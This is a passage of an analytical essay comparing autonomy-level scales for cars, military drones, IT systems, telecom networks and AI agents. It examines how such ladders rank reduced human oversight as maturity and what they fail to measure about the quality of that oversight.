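Level 3 has been the least successful step. Waymo opposed it, arguing that handing control back to a person at speed is risky, and the research on monitoring that Canellas and Haga cite gives some support to that view. Audi announced a level 3 function for traffic jams in 2017 and dropped it in 2020 without ever activating it for customers. Honda leased about a hundred cars with a similar function in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in parts of the United States, but paused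 it in early 2026 because of high costs and modest demand. Defining the level may have encouraged some companies to try it, but evidently did not oblige them to build for it or to keep selling a product that did poorly.

Marketing shows more clearly that people read the numbers as a ranking. Companies advertise "Level 2+" for systems that do more than an ordinary level 2 system, such as letting drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways, though they must still watch the road. SAE's standard doesn't allow fractional or qualified levels, and its committee chair told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering that "there are no in-betweens". Because the driver's duties are the same with or without the plus sign, it adds nothing by SAE's criteria and makes sense only to a buyer who thinks that closer to 3 is better.

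The "Level 2+" label may also be convenient for legal reasons. Some US states have defined autonomous vehicles roughly as those at level 3 and above. Nevada's first law on self-driving cars exempted driver-assistance systems after carmakers made clear that they did not want the law to cover those systems. A company that sells "Level 2+" can therefore present its car to customers as advanced while keeping it outside rules written for automated driving.

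### What drivers understood

Drivers more often see a brand name than a level number. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers on the names of five level 2 systems. The survey found that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". No more than about a third thought so for any of the other names, such as "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist". All five systems required the driver to pay attention, so the differences came at least partly from the names, or from what people had heard about the products.

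The survey tested brand names, not level numbers, so it can't show that "level 2" misleads anyone. If anything, drivers who knew that all five systems were level 2, and understood the term, would have answered more cautiously. Templeton suspects that the numbering played a small part in the deaths of some Tesla drivers, who may have thought their cars were almost driverless. That is plausible, but Templeton offers no evidence of what those drivers had read or believed, and notes that Tesla regularly warned its customers to keep watching.

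### The people behind driverless cars

In late 2026, the main commercial form of level 4 on public roads is the driverless taxi, which runs in selected cities, and no company sells a level 5 car. People still help these taxis. When a Waymo car can't interpret a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote employee, who may suggest a way around, but the car's own system continues to do the driving.

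SAE's 2018 table of roles listed only a dispatcher as a possible remote user at levels 4 and 5. The 2021 edition added a "remote assistant" and distinguished that role from a remote driver, who operates the car from a distance. The distinction affects the level, because a function that sometimes relies on a remote person to take over after a failure is level 3. If the car can always bring itself to a safe stop and the person only helps it continue the trip, the function is level 4.

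Under these definitions, a company can reach level 4 by moving people out of the car and employing them as remote assistants. That may well be safer than having a bored test driver in the car, if the assistants get clear information and enough time to respond. But two services can both be level 4 even if one has an assistant for every five cars and the other has one for every hundred. The standard does not require companies to disclose how many assistants they employ or how long a stopped car waits for one.

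## Military autonomy levels: separate scales and the advice to abandon them

The US military was using numbered autonomy levels for its drones more than a decade before SAE did the same for cars. In 2000 a Defense Department program on fixed-wing aircraft needed a way to measure autonomy, and the Air Force Research Laboratory supplied ten Autonomous Control Levels. Other agencies wrote their own scales, and a government working group tried to combine them. In 2012 the Pentagon's scientific advisers recommended abandoning the levels.

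### From remote control to swarms

The Autonomous Control Levels begin with a remotely guided aircraft at level 1. At level 2 the aircraft monitors its own condition, at level 3 it adapts to failures and flight conditions, and at level 4 it replans its route on board. The remaining levels describe groups of aircraft: coordination (5), tactical replanning (6), tactical goals (7), distributed control (8), strategic goals (9) and "fully autonomous swarms" (10).

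Only the bottom label implies anything about what a person does. A single aircraft that needs no help can't rank above level 4, because every higher level requires a group. The Defense Department's *UAS Roadmap 2005* (2005) notes that by 1989 an experimental drone called Condor had flown from takeoff to landing without human intervention. So the levels measure how much an aircraft or group of aircraft can work out for itself, and they don't specify how many people are watching.

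Both the 2005 roadmap and *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002) chart a trend in autonomy, with the ten levels on one axis and the years 1955 to 2025 on the other. The chart shows aircraft then in service, such as the Predator and the Global Hawk, and goals for combat drones still in development. Elsewhere, the 2005 roadmap treats the Predator and the Global Hawk as examples of two different approaches, because a pilot flies the Predator over a data link while the Global Hawk relies on its own computers. The chart makes this choice between approaches look like a difference in progress.

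Some of the people involved saw removing the operator as the goal. Clough (2002), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, described the laboratory's work as moving the human from pilot to operator to supervisor, and ultimately to mere customer. But the military also had reasons for pursuing autonomy that were unrelated to any scale. The 2005 roadmap attributes 70% of aircraft losses outside combat to human error and predicts that software will reduce them, since engineers can correct a program after each accident. The 2002 roadmap adds that the services would probably need to adjust autonomy to the rules of engagement, which differ between peacekeeping and open war. The chart can't show this adjustment, which would make a drone's abilities only an upper limit on what commanders let it do.

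### ALFUS and its three scores

By 2004 the Army Science Board, the Army Maneuver Support Center, NASA and others had also described levels of autonomy, according to the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had brought these agencies together in July 2003 to agree on common terms and measures. Their first client was Future Combat Systems, an Army program that planned a large family of robots. The group originally wanted a summary scale from 0 to 10 but came to doubt that one number could describe autonomy.

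NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) explains the problem with a washing machine. It runs a whole cycle without anyone's help, yet nobody would call it highly autonomous, because its task is simple and nothing unexpected happens inside the drum. ALFUS therefore scores a vehicle on three separate axes:

- Human independence: how much of the mission people spend planning for the vehicle or intervening, how detailed their instructions are, and how heavy their workload is.
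- Mission complexity: how many subtasks the mission has, how much the vehicle must cooperate with others, and how much it has to plan as it goes.
- Environmental difficulty: how hard it is to find an acceptable action. One proposed measure divides all the choices open to the vehicle by the number that would work. In the middle of a flat field every direction works, so the ratio is 1, and it rises as the good choices become rarer.

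Evaluators split a mission into subtasks, rate each one on the relevant measures, and average the ratings upward to score the whole mission on each axis. In NIST's illustration, a subtask gets 6 on a measure with weight 1 and 8 on a measure with weight 1.2, for a combined score of (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. The formula divides by the number of measures instead of the sum of the weights, so two perfect tens would give 11. NIST listed the rules for weights among the matters still to settle.

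The group considered merging the three axes. NIST gives three sets of scores that each add up to 15 and asks whether the total is useful. The following scores are invented, but they show what information would be lost by merging them.

| Vehicle | Mission complexity | Environmental difficulty | Human independence | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply truck on a dirt road | 4 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 5 |
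| Search robot in a collapsed building | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 5 |

In NIST's reference table, a human independence score of 7 corresponds to people interacting with the vehicle 6% to 35% of the time, and a score of 1 to 66% to 95%. On a ten-hour mission, the truck would need a person for between 36 minutes and three and a half hours, and the robot for between about six and a half and nine and a half hours. An officer who knew only that both vehicles were "level 5" couldn't tell how many operators to send.

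The average also hides how a vehicle improved. Suppose the Army wants the truck to reach an average of 6, which takes three more points. Engineers could enable it to handle rougher ground and harder missions, or they could raise only its human independence score from 7 to 10, where human interaction approaches zero. Both changes count as equal progress in the average, although only the second takes away the remaining human control.

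*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, a set of slides by Huang, the framework's editor, discusses the same difficulty within the mission axis. Adding up the measures is simple, but the final number "may be misleading or vague". Taking the lowest measure gives more assurance but requires demanding and expensive designs. Under that rule, the invented truck would get 4 and the invented robot 1. This would distinguish them, but the truck's number would not reflect anything about its operator. By 2007 the group generally thought that a single index was an oversimplification, and its diagram of the framework showed the index grayed out.

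Even with separate axes, it is unclear what human independence measures. An hour of steering and an hour of watching a screen might both count as an hour of interaction. NIST considered dividing the time into controlling, monitoring and gathering sensor data, which would have separated some of the oversight roles, but left this for later. Higher scores on the axis also still mean less human involvement. The group considered whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot that works alone, and concluded that it might, in a completely different context.

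### The advice to abandon levels

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed many of the studies of autonomy levels that the Department of Defense had funded. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), calls these studies "counter-productive" because they direct attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. The board recommended that the department drop the levels.

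The board had several reasons for advising against autonomy levels. A drone can hold its course by itself while a person chooses what to look at, so the drone is at more than one level at once. The division of work also changes during a mission, whereas assigning a vehicle a level implies that it stays there. The board traced most of the military schemes to popularized versions of Sheridan's early work, which the services had turned into a development plan.

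According to the board, this led to worse machines because programs set milestones for the computer functions at a given level rather than for the best combination of person and machine. Developers therefore neglected the displays and tools that let operators confirm what the system was doing. The designs were brittle, and when conditions changed, the military had to add people to compensate.

This is stronger evidence than the critics of SAE's levels had, because the board was describing actual military plans and milestones. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the levels. The board also blames wartime urgency, which sent drones to Iraq and Afghanistan before anyone had worked out how to use or staff them, and it doesn't compare programs that used levels with programs that didn't. The report makes it credible that levels misdirected some engineering, but doesn't establish how much.

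### Dividing the work instead

The board proposed that designers decide explicitly which mental tasks go to the person and which to the computer, and look at each design in three ways.

One is by echelon, or position in the chain of command. An operator controls a vehicle and its sensors, a team leader plans and coordinates, and a mission commander assigns resources. The computer might convert a route into steering commands for the operator, suggest courses of action to the team leader, and work out for the commander which of several dozen aircraft should go to which target. A vehicle's autonomy level would cover only the computer's help to the operator.

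Autonomy can also be described by phase of the mission. Before takeoff, software can plan the route while people set limits on what the aircraft may do alone. During the flight, it can follow the route and check whether the plan still fits. At the end, it can land the aircraft and sort the data. How much the person has to do may vary greatly from phase to phase.

Finally, designers should examine five trade-offs, since more autonomy in one place can cause trouble elsewhere:

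- Performing best in expected situations, or coping with surprises. Commanders used drones for far more than the original plans allowed, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol.
- Following a plan efficiently, or checking thoroughly whether it still makes sense.
- Concentrating decisions in one unit, or spreading them over several, which takes more people to coordinate.
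- Seeing one place in detail, or understanding the wider situation. The Predator collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.
- Meeting short-term goals, or long-term ones. Responsibility matters here too, because a poor division of duties can lead people to trust the machine too much or too little.

An autonomy level is a poor guide to staffing. A higher level for the Predator, for example, would not have reduced its analysts' work, and might have increased it if the aircraft had then collected more video. But the framework is much harder to use than a number, and its five trade-offs, three echelons and several phases are harder to write into a contract than "level 6".

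### Critics of levels who wanted more autonomy

The department had asked the board to find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively", and the board concluded that the military was using too little. Its advice to drop levels wasn't meant to protect oversight. Two soldiers often operated one small drone, for instance, with one flying and the other watching raw video. The board thought existing technology could replace them with a single part-time operator in charge of several drones. It also estimated that 30% of the Predator's operating costs could come down if the aircraft took off and landed by itself.

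The board objected to levels partly because they frightened people. It argued that a scale ending in full autonomy encourages commanders to imagine machines acting without limits, when no machine is fully autonomous, just as there are "no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines." The board's own framework is meant to show where people still do work by hand, so that designers can find promising places to automate. An organization could follow the board's advice completely and end up with far fewer people checking its machines.

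It could also end up with better oversight if it spent some of the savings on clearer displays and on people who handle surprises, both of which the board wanted. But the board's assurance that humans supervise every autonomous system "at some level" does not guarantee better oversight, because it would still hold if one supervisor had fifty drones and no time to look at any of them.

### A weapons rule without a ladder

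In November 2012, four months after the board's report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Despite the word "levels", the directive contains no numbered scale and doesn't treat a more autonomous weapon as more advanced.

The directive does sort weapons into categories by what the operator decides. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, though some have an operator who supervises them and can stop an engagement. A weapon's category helps determine how much scrutiny it gets. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts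 certain supervised systems, such as those that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attack. More autonomy generally makes approval harder to get, so the categories give developers no reason to aim for the highest level of autonomy.

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require approval for each action. What counts as appropriate judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances. For a ship's missile defense system, it may mean deciding when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. The directive also requires testing, training and controls that operators can understand. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request further instructions.

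This flexibility has drawn criticism. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the 2012 guidelines led to calls for an executive order declaring that attacks with fully autonomous weapons violate the law of war. The Pentagon kept its approach when it revised the directive in January 2023, and that version was still in force in early 2026. The weakness of this approach is that outsiders can't easily check whether the level of human judgment is "appropriate". A numbered scale would be easier to audit, but the number wouldn't show whether the person's judgment was any good.

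### The return of the levels

Ten years after the Defense Science Board advised abandoning autonomy levels, the Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from an air power think tank, called for a new framework of levels for the Air Force. It argued that the Pentagon's drone categories ignore autonomy and that ALFUS doesn't deal specifically with aircraft. The proposed framework separates core functions, which an aircraft needs to fly without direct human control, from mission functions. In *美空軍無人機自主能力之分級*, an article that Taiwan's defense ministry published in Chinese translation, Deptula, Penny and Olsen (2022) propose five levels and hope the Air Force will adopt them to help its units communicate.

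The drone industry has made a similar case. Palladyne AI's *From Remote Control to Collaborative Swarm Intelligence* criticizes companies for using "autonomous swarm" to describe anything from basic collision avoidance to machines that reason together, and offers levels of swarm autonomy as a counterpart to SAE's driving levels. The criticism is reasonable, though a vendor has an interest in a scale that ranks more capable software higher. The scale runs from remote control to collaborating swarms, much as the Air Force's scale did in 2000.

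The U.S. Air Force has described something closer to the board's approach, which it calls flexible autonomy. Control of a function or a whole vehicle passes back and forth between the airman and the machine as circumstances change. The plan keeps levels as settings for individual functions, from fully manual upward, and an airman can lower them again.

How much autonomy to allow is also now a separate question from how much is possible. Defense Daily's *Level of Allowed Autonomy Key Question for U.S. Air Force on Skyborg* presented it that way for Skyborg, a program to develop low-cost drones. Some officers want people to do less of the flying. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft, said that having a pilot physically fly each Predator or Reaper "can't happen in the future". Baker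 wanted one pilot in charge of a fleet of small drones, but he wanted a human to keep deciding on airstrikes.

Plans for autonomous wingmen, drones that accompany a crewed aircraft, divide the work in the same way. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the drones would fly and maneuver largely by themselves while a human flight lead monitors them (on the loop), but they would need the flight lead's consent before using any weapon (in the loop).

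## Telecom and computer operations: levels that rise as people do less

The Air Force wants humans to keep consenting to weapons use even where they no longer fly the aircraft. In computer and telecom operations, companies have been more willing to let machines make decisions, because there are far more decisions than staff can review, skilled staff are expensive, and a wrong command usually causes an outage rather than a death. These industries have produced several scales that treat greater autonomy as greater maturity.

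### IBM's autonomic levels

In 2001 IBM announced autonomic computing, a program to build computer systems that configure, repair, tune and protect themselves. It was named after the part of the nervous system that runs vital functions without conscious effort. Ganek and Corbi (2003), in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, argued that systems had become too complex for people to manage. They attributed about 40% of outages to operator error, which they blamed on complexity and the pressure to decide within seconds rather than poor training. That is a good reason to automate routine work, although the figure doesn't count the outages that operators prevented.

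IBM expected its customers to get there in five steps.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Basic | Produces data in many separate places | Set up, watch and replace each part by hand |
| 2 Managed | Collects the data on fewer screens | Analyze the data and act |
| 3 Predictive | Recognizes patterns and recommends actions | Approve and start the actions |
| 4 Adaptive | Takes the actions itself | Check performance against service agreements |
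| 5 Autonomic | Runs according to business policies | Watch business results and change the objectives |

People approve each action at level 3 but not at level 4, which IBM's chart describes as having "minimal human interaction". They still set goals at level 5. Ganek and Corbi expected companies to move from level 3 to level 4 as the technology improved and staff became more comfortable with the system's advice. Comfort is a weak test, since people may be comfortable with advice because it is good or because they have stopped checking it.

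The scale also includes process maturity. In a second table, Ganek and Corbi describe a level 1 company's processes as informal and reactive, and a level 2 company's as documented and improved over time, much as in CMMI. From level 4 upward, however, companies progress by automating their practices. A company with excellent procedures and careful measurements would stay at level 3 if its staff approved every change. IBM's presentation *Autonomic Computing* (2004) calls the steps "Levels of Autonomic Computing Maturity" and uses an IBM security product as an example of a system that protects itself, so IBM had a commercial interest in customers wanting to move up the levels.

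### The Zero Trust Maturity Model

Automation has a different purpose in the *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Zero trust" security assumes that an intruder may already be inside the network, so it checks each request for access instead of trusting everyone who has logged in. A 2021 executive order told federal agencies to plan for this approach, and CISA offers its model as one of many ways to do so.

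The model has four stages, which CISA applies separately to identity, devices, networks, applications and data. At the "Traditional" stage, staff manually configure accounts and permissions and respond to incidents. The top stage, "Optimal", has "fully automated, just-in-time lifecycles", meaning the system grants access when someone needs it and withdraws it afterwards. For example, an accountant who moves to another department may keep access to the payroll at the Traditional stage until an administrator remembers to remove it, whereas at the Optimal stage the system would remove it automatically.

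In this case people do less and the agency has tighter control over who can read the payroll. At the top stage, CISA also requires continuous monitoring and a central view of the whole organization, and it wants agencies to keep overseeing how they develop automated security functions. But its short definitions of the stages don't specify who checks whether the automatic rules are right, for instance when they lock out someone who needs access. The model ranks automation as more mature, but mainly as a way to supervise users more closely, so a high rating doesn't by itself show that an agency has weakened its oversight.

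### Who does what on TM Forum's ladder

The most developed combined ladder is for telecom networks. TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and technology suppliers, began its Autonomous Networks Project in 2019 and uses six levels, numbered 0 to 5 like SAE's. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) describes them as a way for operators to measure their progress. A parallel standard, ETSI's *Levels of autonomous network* (2024), comes from 3GPP, the group that writes the technical standards for mobile networks. It defines the five activities that both schemes assess:

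- Awareness: collecting and cleaning data about the network, such as alarms and performance figures.
- Analysis: finding problems and their causes, predicting new ones and recommending solutions.
- Decision: evaluating the recommended solutions and choosing what to do.
- Execution: carrying out the choice, for instance by changing an antenna's settings.
- Intent: turning a goal from the operator or a customer into detailed instructions, then checking whether the network has met it.

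A network's level depends on whether people, the system or both perform each activity. TM Forum and 3GPP name some levels differently but divide the work the same way.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
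| 3 | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

Suppose calls keep dropping in one district. At level 3, the system detects the problem and makes the repair, but engineers help it find the cause and choose a fix. At level 4, the system does all of this, and people help translate a goal such as "fewer dropped calls" into targets it can use. At level 5, the system also translates the goal. TM Forum describes the move to level 4 as a change from systems that assist humans to humans who assist machines.

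It is less clear who sets the goals at level 5. 3GPP defines intent handling as starting from a goal that an operator or customer supplies, so a level 5 network could still take its goals from people. TM Forum expects level 5 machines to generate their own intents, which would remove people from goal setting too. It gives the example of a network deciding whether to prioritize customer experience or its carbon footprint.

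TM Forum's level 4 design for managing faults still has humans review high-risk commands and lets staff take over from the system when necessary. Under ETSI's version of the standard, a decision that a human has reviewed takes priority over a conflicting machine decision at every level, including level 5. However, the rule doesn't require anyone to review decisions, so it has no effect if nobody does.

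*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that manage networks, treats both schemes as classifications of how much of the decision loop the system controls. The table alone supports that reading, but the 3GPP and TM Forum texts also treat higher levels as better. 3GPP calls a network that governs itself with "minimal to no human intervention" the ultimate goal. TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* (2023) makes the levels one component of an Autonomous Operations Maturity Model. That model also scores strategy, culture and data, according to TM Forum's *GB1042E Autonomous Operations Maturity Model Scoring Methodology v1.0.0*, so more autonomy counts as more mature but is not the only factor in an operator's overall maturity.

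### One score for one scenario

TM Forum assigns a level to a scenario, which combines a type of work with a part of the network. One scenario is fault management in the radio access network, the base stations and antennas that connect to people's phones. An operator's software might repair most radio faults by itself but need people to plan new sites, and a single level for the whole network would hide that difference. Levels 1 to 4 therefore apply to selected scenarios, and only level 5 covers all of them.

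A scenario can be very narrow. In June 2026 the Australian operator NBN Co, working with the equipment maker Ericsson, received a validated score of 4.0 for managing a weather condition that bends radio signals, in one service on the fixed wireless network (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). An AI agent predicts the disruption, finds the cause, makes a fix and can reverse it. It does this without human intervention "in the standard operational flow", a phrase that doesn't specify what people do when something unusual happens.

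As with a CMMI rating, readers can easily assume that such a result applies to the whole company. Operators encourage this when they publish an overall level, which averages the levels of scenarios that differ in difficulty and importance. An operator could raise its average by automating several easy jobs while the difficult ones still depend on its engineers.

### What handing over one decision adds to the score

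Under 3GPP's method, the evaluator assigns a level by choosing a scenario, matching the operator's workflow to a standard list of tasks, and comparing who performs each task with the level descriptions. The result is a whole number. ETSI's *Study on evaluation of autonomous network levels* (2025) says a finer score would help distinguish systems at the same level, but leaves the calculation to the evaluator because it depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

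TM Forum calculates a finer score with a questionnaire. Each question has a weight and four possible answers. One published question, with a weight of 5%, asks whether the system automatically collects data about radio faults. The answers are:

- A: yes, the system does it automatically.
- B: partially, because people define the rules or templates for collection.
- C: partially, because people select which data to collect.
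- D: no, people use the system to collect the data.

TM Forum's blueprint doesn't give the points for each answer, so this example assumes 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. The 4 for A fits NBN Co's result, since the company gave the highest answer in all eight areas and scored 4.0. Suppose an operator answers A to every question except one about who chooses the repair, which is also weighted 5%. Its system recommends a repair and an engineer must approve it, which the evaluator counts as C. The score is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.9. If the operator stops requiring approval, the answer becomes A and the score rises to 4.0.

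The same change raises the scenario a full level on 3GPP's scale. The scenario fits level 3 while the engineer approves repairs, because the decision is shared, and level 4 once the system decides alone, provided it also helps with intent. The table compares four ways of overseeing the same system.

| How people oversee the repairs | 3GPP level | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer approves every repair after a glance | 3 | 3.9 |
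| An engineer approves every repair, with good data and time to refuse | 3 | 3.9 |
| The system decides, and engineers audit a sample every week | 4 | 4.0 |
| The system decides, and nobody checks afterwards | 4 | 4.0 |

Neither 3GPP's table nor TM Forum's published sample questions measure the quality of the remaining oversight. 3GPP doesn't distinguish between ways of sharing a task between people and systems, because it leaves that to each scenario. An operator therefore gets no credit for improving its engineers' displays or giving them more time, and it gets the same credit for dropping a useful check as for dropping a useless one.

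Operators also track results such as the average time to repair a fault and the number of major faults. A system that often chose the wrong repair would probably do badly on both, but these results are separate from the level. ETSI's study lists less human intervention as a benefit because it lowers costs and speeds up the work. For fault management, it proposes measuring the number of faults and how quickly the operator recovers from them, but not how many mistaken repairs people caught. An operator could therefore stop requiring people to approve repairs without knowing what mistakes they had prevented.

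### From pledges to validated levels

Operators can pledge to work rapidly toward level 4 by signing TM Forum's Autonomous Networks Manifesto. More than 60 companies had signed by late 2024, and 95 operators and technology companies had signed by August 2026. The research firm Analysys Mason, in *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs* (2024), counted fourteen operators that had announced they would reach level 4 in some of their operations by 2025.

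At first, operators mostly assessed themselves, and TM Forum warned in its blueprint that the levels they reported did not allow a true comparison. TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment* reports that Qian Bing, a research and development director at China Telecom, predicted at an event in Bangkok that without external review, every operator would reach level 4 by 2025. Qian also wanted assessors to consider whether customers' experience had improved and whether anyone used the new functions, since a high level is worth little if a system costs too much or nobody wants it.

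Some operators arranged checks of their own. The Singtel group, which owns or has stakes in several Asian operators, had its Thai affiliate AIS review the others' scores and their reasons for them. In 2024 two dozen operators tried TM Forum's common questionnaire. The first round showed that the questions needed revision before anyone could compare the results, so TM Forum changed them and most participants repeated the exercise.

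TM Forum made a validation service generally available in 2025. An evaluator trained by TM Forum scores the scenario, and the operator submits the result for an independent audit. The Danish operator TDC NET, working with Ericsson, was the first to have a level 4 formally validated, for saving energy in its radio network. TM Forum promoted the service as a way for early adopters to "signal their competitive edge", which suggests it expected operators to use their levels in marketing. By June 2026 it had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, and 81% of operators were aiming for level 4 or above by 2030, according to Telecoms Tech News.

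Validation makes it harder for operators to exaggerate, but TM Forum isn't a neutral judge of whether a high level is desirable. It defines the levels, campaigns for level 4, validates the scores and gives out awards. Staff from Ericsson and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, which supply technology for reaching higher levels, contributed to the blueprint and helped develop the assessment tool. These interests don't make the scores wrong, but they may help explain why the scores measure how much work the system does more closely than how well people supervise it.

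### China Mobile's "dark" operations center

China Mobile, which has about a billion mobile customers, had one of the most ambitious targets. In 2023 its researcher Lingli Deng said the company wanted to reach level 4 by 2025 for almost all its services. Its average level was then 2.85, and its headquarters set the levels that its technical domains had to reach each year. Deng doubted that operators would ever use level 5 in their working networks, because they would be unwilling to exclude humans entirely. TM Forum's *China Mobile aims for widespread network autonomy by 2025*, which reports these remarks, describes the levels as a maturity model.

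By the end of 2023 China Mobile reported an overall level of 3.2. It then planned a "lights-out factory" for network operations, where work would pass from one automated step to the next without human intervention. It aimed to replace 5,000 person-years of labor with machines. It also wanted fewer faults, faster handling of complaints and more staff in customer service roles, so the labor savings didn't all have to come from layoffs.

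In Guangdong province, China Mobile dealt with 30,000 fault tickets a month for the links between its base stations and its core network. Experts spent an average of 45 minutes on each, or 22,500 hours a month, roughly the full-time work of 140 people. Activating one of these links took 54 steps, 41 of which involved people. China Mobile and Huawei built AI agents to diagnose faults and handle complaints, and tested them in Guangdong and Zhejiang before starting a national rollout.

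TM Forum gave China Mobile its Excellence Award for Autonomous Networks for the result. TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center* describes a "dark" operations center as one where "the need for human oversight of critical functions is eliminated". It presents this as part of the achievement, alongside faster repairs and a reduction in labor equivalent to 5,500 people a year. About three quarters of the reduction was in network operations and the rest in customer operations.

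The "dark" operations center still relied on many people. The 5,500 people were about 10% of the workforce in those areas, so about 90% of the labor remained. In Hangzhou, more than 100 maintenance engineers used the new radio fault system every day and closed over 8,000 tickets a month. Those figures are from the first deployment in 2023, so the system began as a tool for a large staff, though China Mobile may since have reduced the number of engineers. TM Forum's design for level 4 also keeps human review of high-risk commands, so "eliminated" probably overstates what China Mobile did.

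It is also unclear how widely China Mobile reached its target. TM Forum credits the company with level 4 in its operations center, but the 2025 announcement of the validation service described it as "nearing" level 4 across several domains. That is well short of the target of level 4 for almost all its services, though the announcement came before the end of the year.

The figures for labor and performance come from China Mobile, whose partner Huawei sells network automation. China Mobile also reported an 80% reduction in major network faults in 2023. If that is accurate, the network became more reliable while people did less of the work, and reliability matters more to customers than how many engineers were watching. The reduction doesn't show that every check the company removed was unnecessary, because new equipment and better data could also have prevented faults.

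### Where most operators are

The target of level 4 by 2025 was too optimistic for most operators. In the second round of TM Forum's 2024 assessments, fault management averaged level 2.8 in radio networks and 2.5 in core networks, which route calls and data. TM Forum called these levels relatively low given what some of the operators had promised. In the Analysys Mason report *Autonomous networks*, van der Lande (2025) found that early attempts at level 4 had limited success.

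Progress since then depends on what is counted. In *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, the consulting firm Bain reports that the average for tested uses rose by about 1.1 points between 2024 and 2025, to 3.7. But the leading operators were starting with the easier uses, and Bain puts most operators at only level 1 or 2 across all their work. Telecoms Tech News reports that in 2026 TM Forum placed most operators between levels 2 and 3. In one TM Forum survey, 21% were at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. At that rate, most of the 81% aiming for level 4 by 2030 will reach it in only a few scenarios.

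In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% of operators reported being at level 4, and 22% of executives expected to be there in three years. IBM's consultants help operators automate and its staff can become certified evaluators, so IBM benefits if operators believe they are in a race to automate. However, a company selling automation has no obvious reason to understate how many customers already have it, so the 6% is more credible than the forecast.

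The business case is also less settled than the awards suggest. TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics*, an account of an industry discussion, says that the link between autonomy and measurable business outcomes "remains fragile", even though TM Forum has an interest in showing that the link is strong. An operator therefore can't assume that reaching the next level will pay for itself.

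The best evidence that operators have kept people involved comes from the research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators and classed 60% of those in the Asia-Pacific region as having advanced autonomy. According to Telecoms Tech News, none of the 50 had removed the human reviewer from exception handling, and level 4 doesn't require this. So even the most autonomous operators have changed what people do without removing them from the process, whether or not the maturity model prompted the change.

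The finding doesn't show how well those reviewers work, or how many unusual cases the systems fail to pass on to them. Telecoms Tech News suggests that anyone who hears a level 4 claim ask what counts as non-standard, how often it happens and who is on duty when it does. An operator can have a validated level of 4.0 without publishing the answers.

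## AI agent ladders: which ones put no human review at the top

Telecom operators largely agree on one set of levels, but companies that use AI agents can choose among many, published by software vendors, researchers and individual programmers. People at the top level supervise the agents on some of these ladders and no longer check the agents' output on others.

### Eight ladders side by side

The table below compares eight ladders. A ladder qualifies if it concerns AI agents or programming with AI, puts its levels in a fixed order, and indicates what people still do at the top. The selection includes ladders from university researchers, large technology companies, smaller vendors and individual programmers. It isn't a random sample, so it can't show how common each design is. The vendors' pages show what vendors tell their customers, but they aren't evidence of what works.

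*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, bases its levels on the role of the agent's user. Microsoft has two ladders, its adoption maturity model and the three "patterns" of work in *The agentic future*. Cisco published its levels through its Outshift unit, and Progress, a data software vendor, published the *Agentic AI Maturity Model*. Dan Shapiro and Steve Yegge each wrote a ladder for programmers. Willison (2026) summarizes Shapiro's in *The Five Levels*, and Today in Tabs quotes Yegge's in *All Gas Town, No Brakes Town* (2026).

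| Publisher | What the levels measure | What people do at the top | Does the publisher treat higher as better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's involvement | Read activity logs; can switch the agent off | No |
| Microsoft, adoption model | Strategy, processes, governance, technology and culture | Exercise judgment and oversee agents | Yes |
| Microsoft, three patterns | How staff and agents divide the work | Set direction; agents check in "as needed" | Yes |
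| Cisco | The agents' technology and abilities | Nothing while the agents work | Yes |
| Ampcome | How much agents may do alone | Tell the system to handle a matter | Yes |
| Progress | Data foundations and scale of use | Oversee agents "where it matters" | Yes |
| Shapiro | How much of the programming people do | Write specifications; nobody reads the code | Mostly |
| Yegge | Tools, permissions and number of agents | Build software that manages the agents | Yes |

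The Cisco and Shapiro ladders most clearly put no human review at the top. In Yegge's, programmers may stop reading code at stage 5 of 8. Feng and colleagues' top level has no approvals either, but they don't recommend it as a goal. Microsoft and Progress keep people as supervisors, though customers must work out what "where it matters" means.

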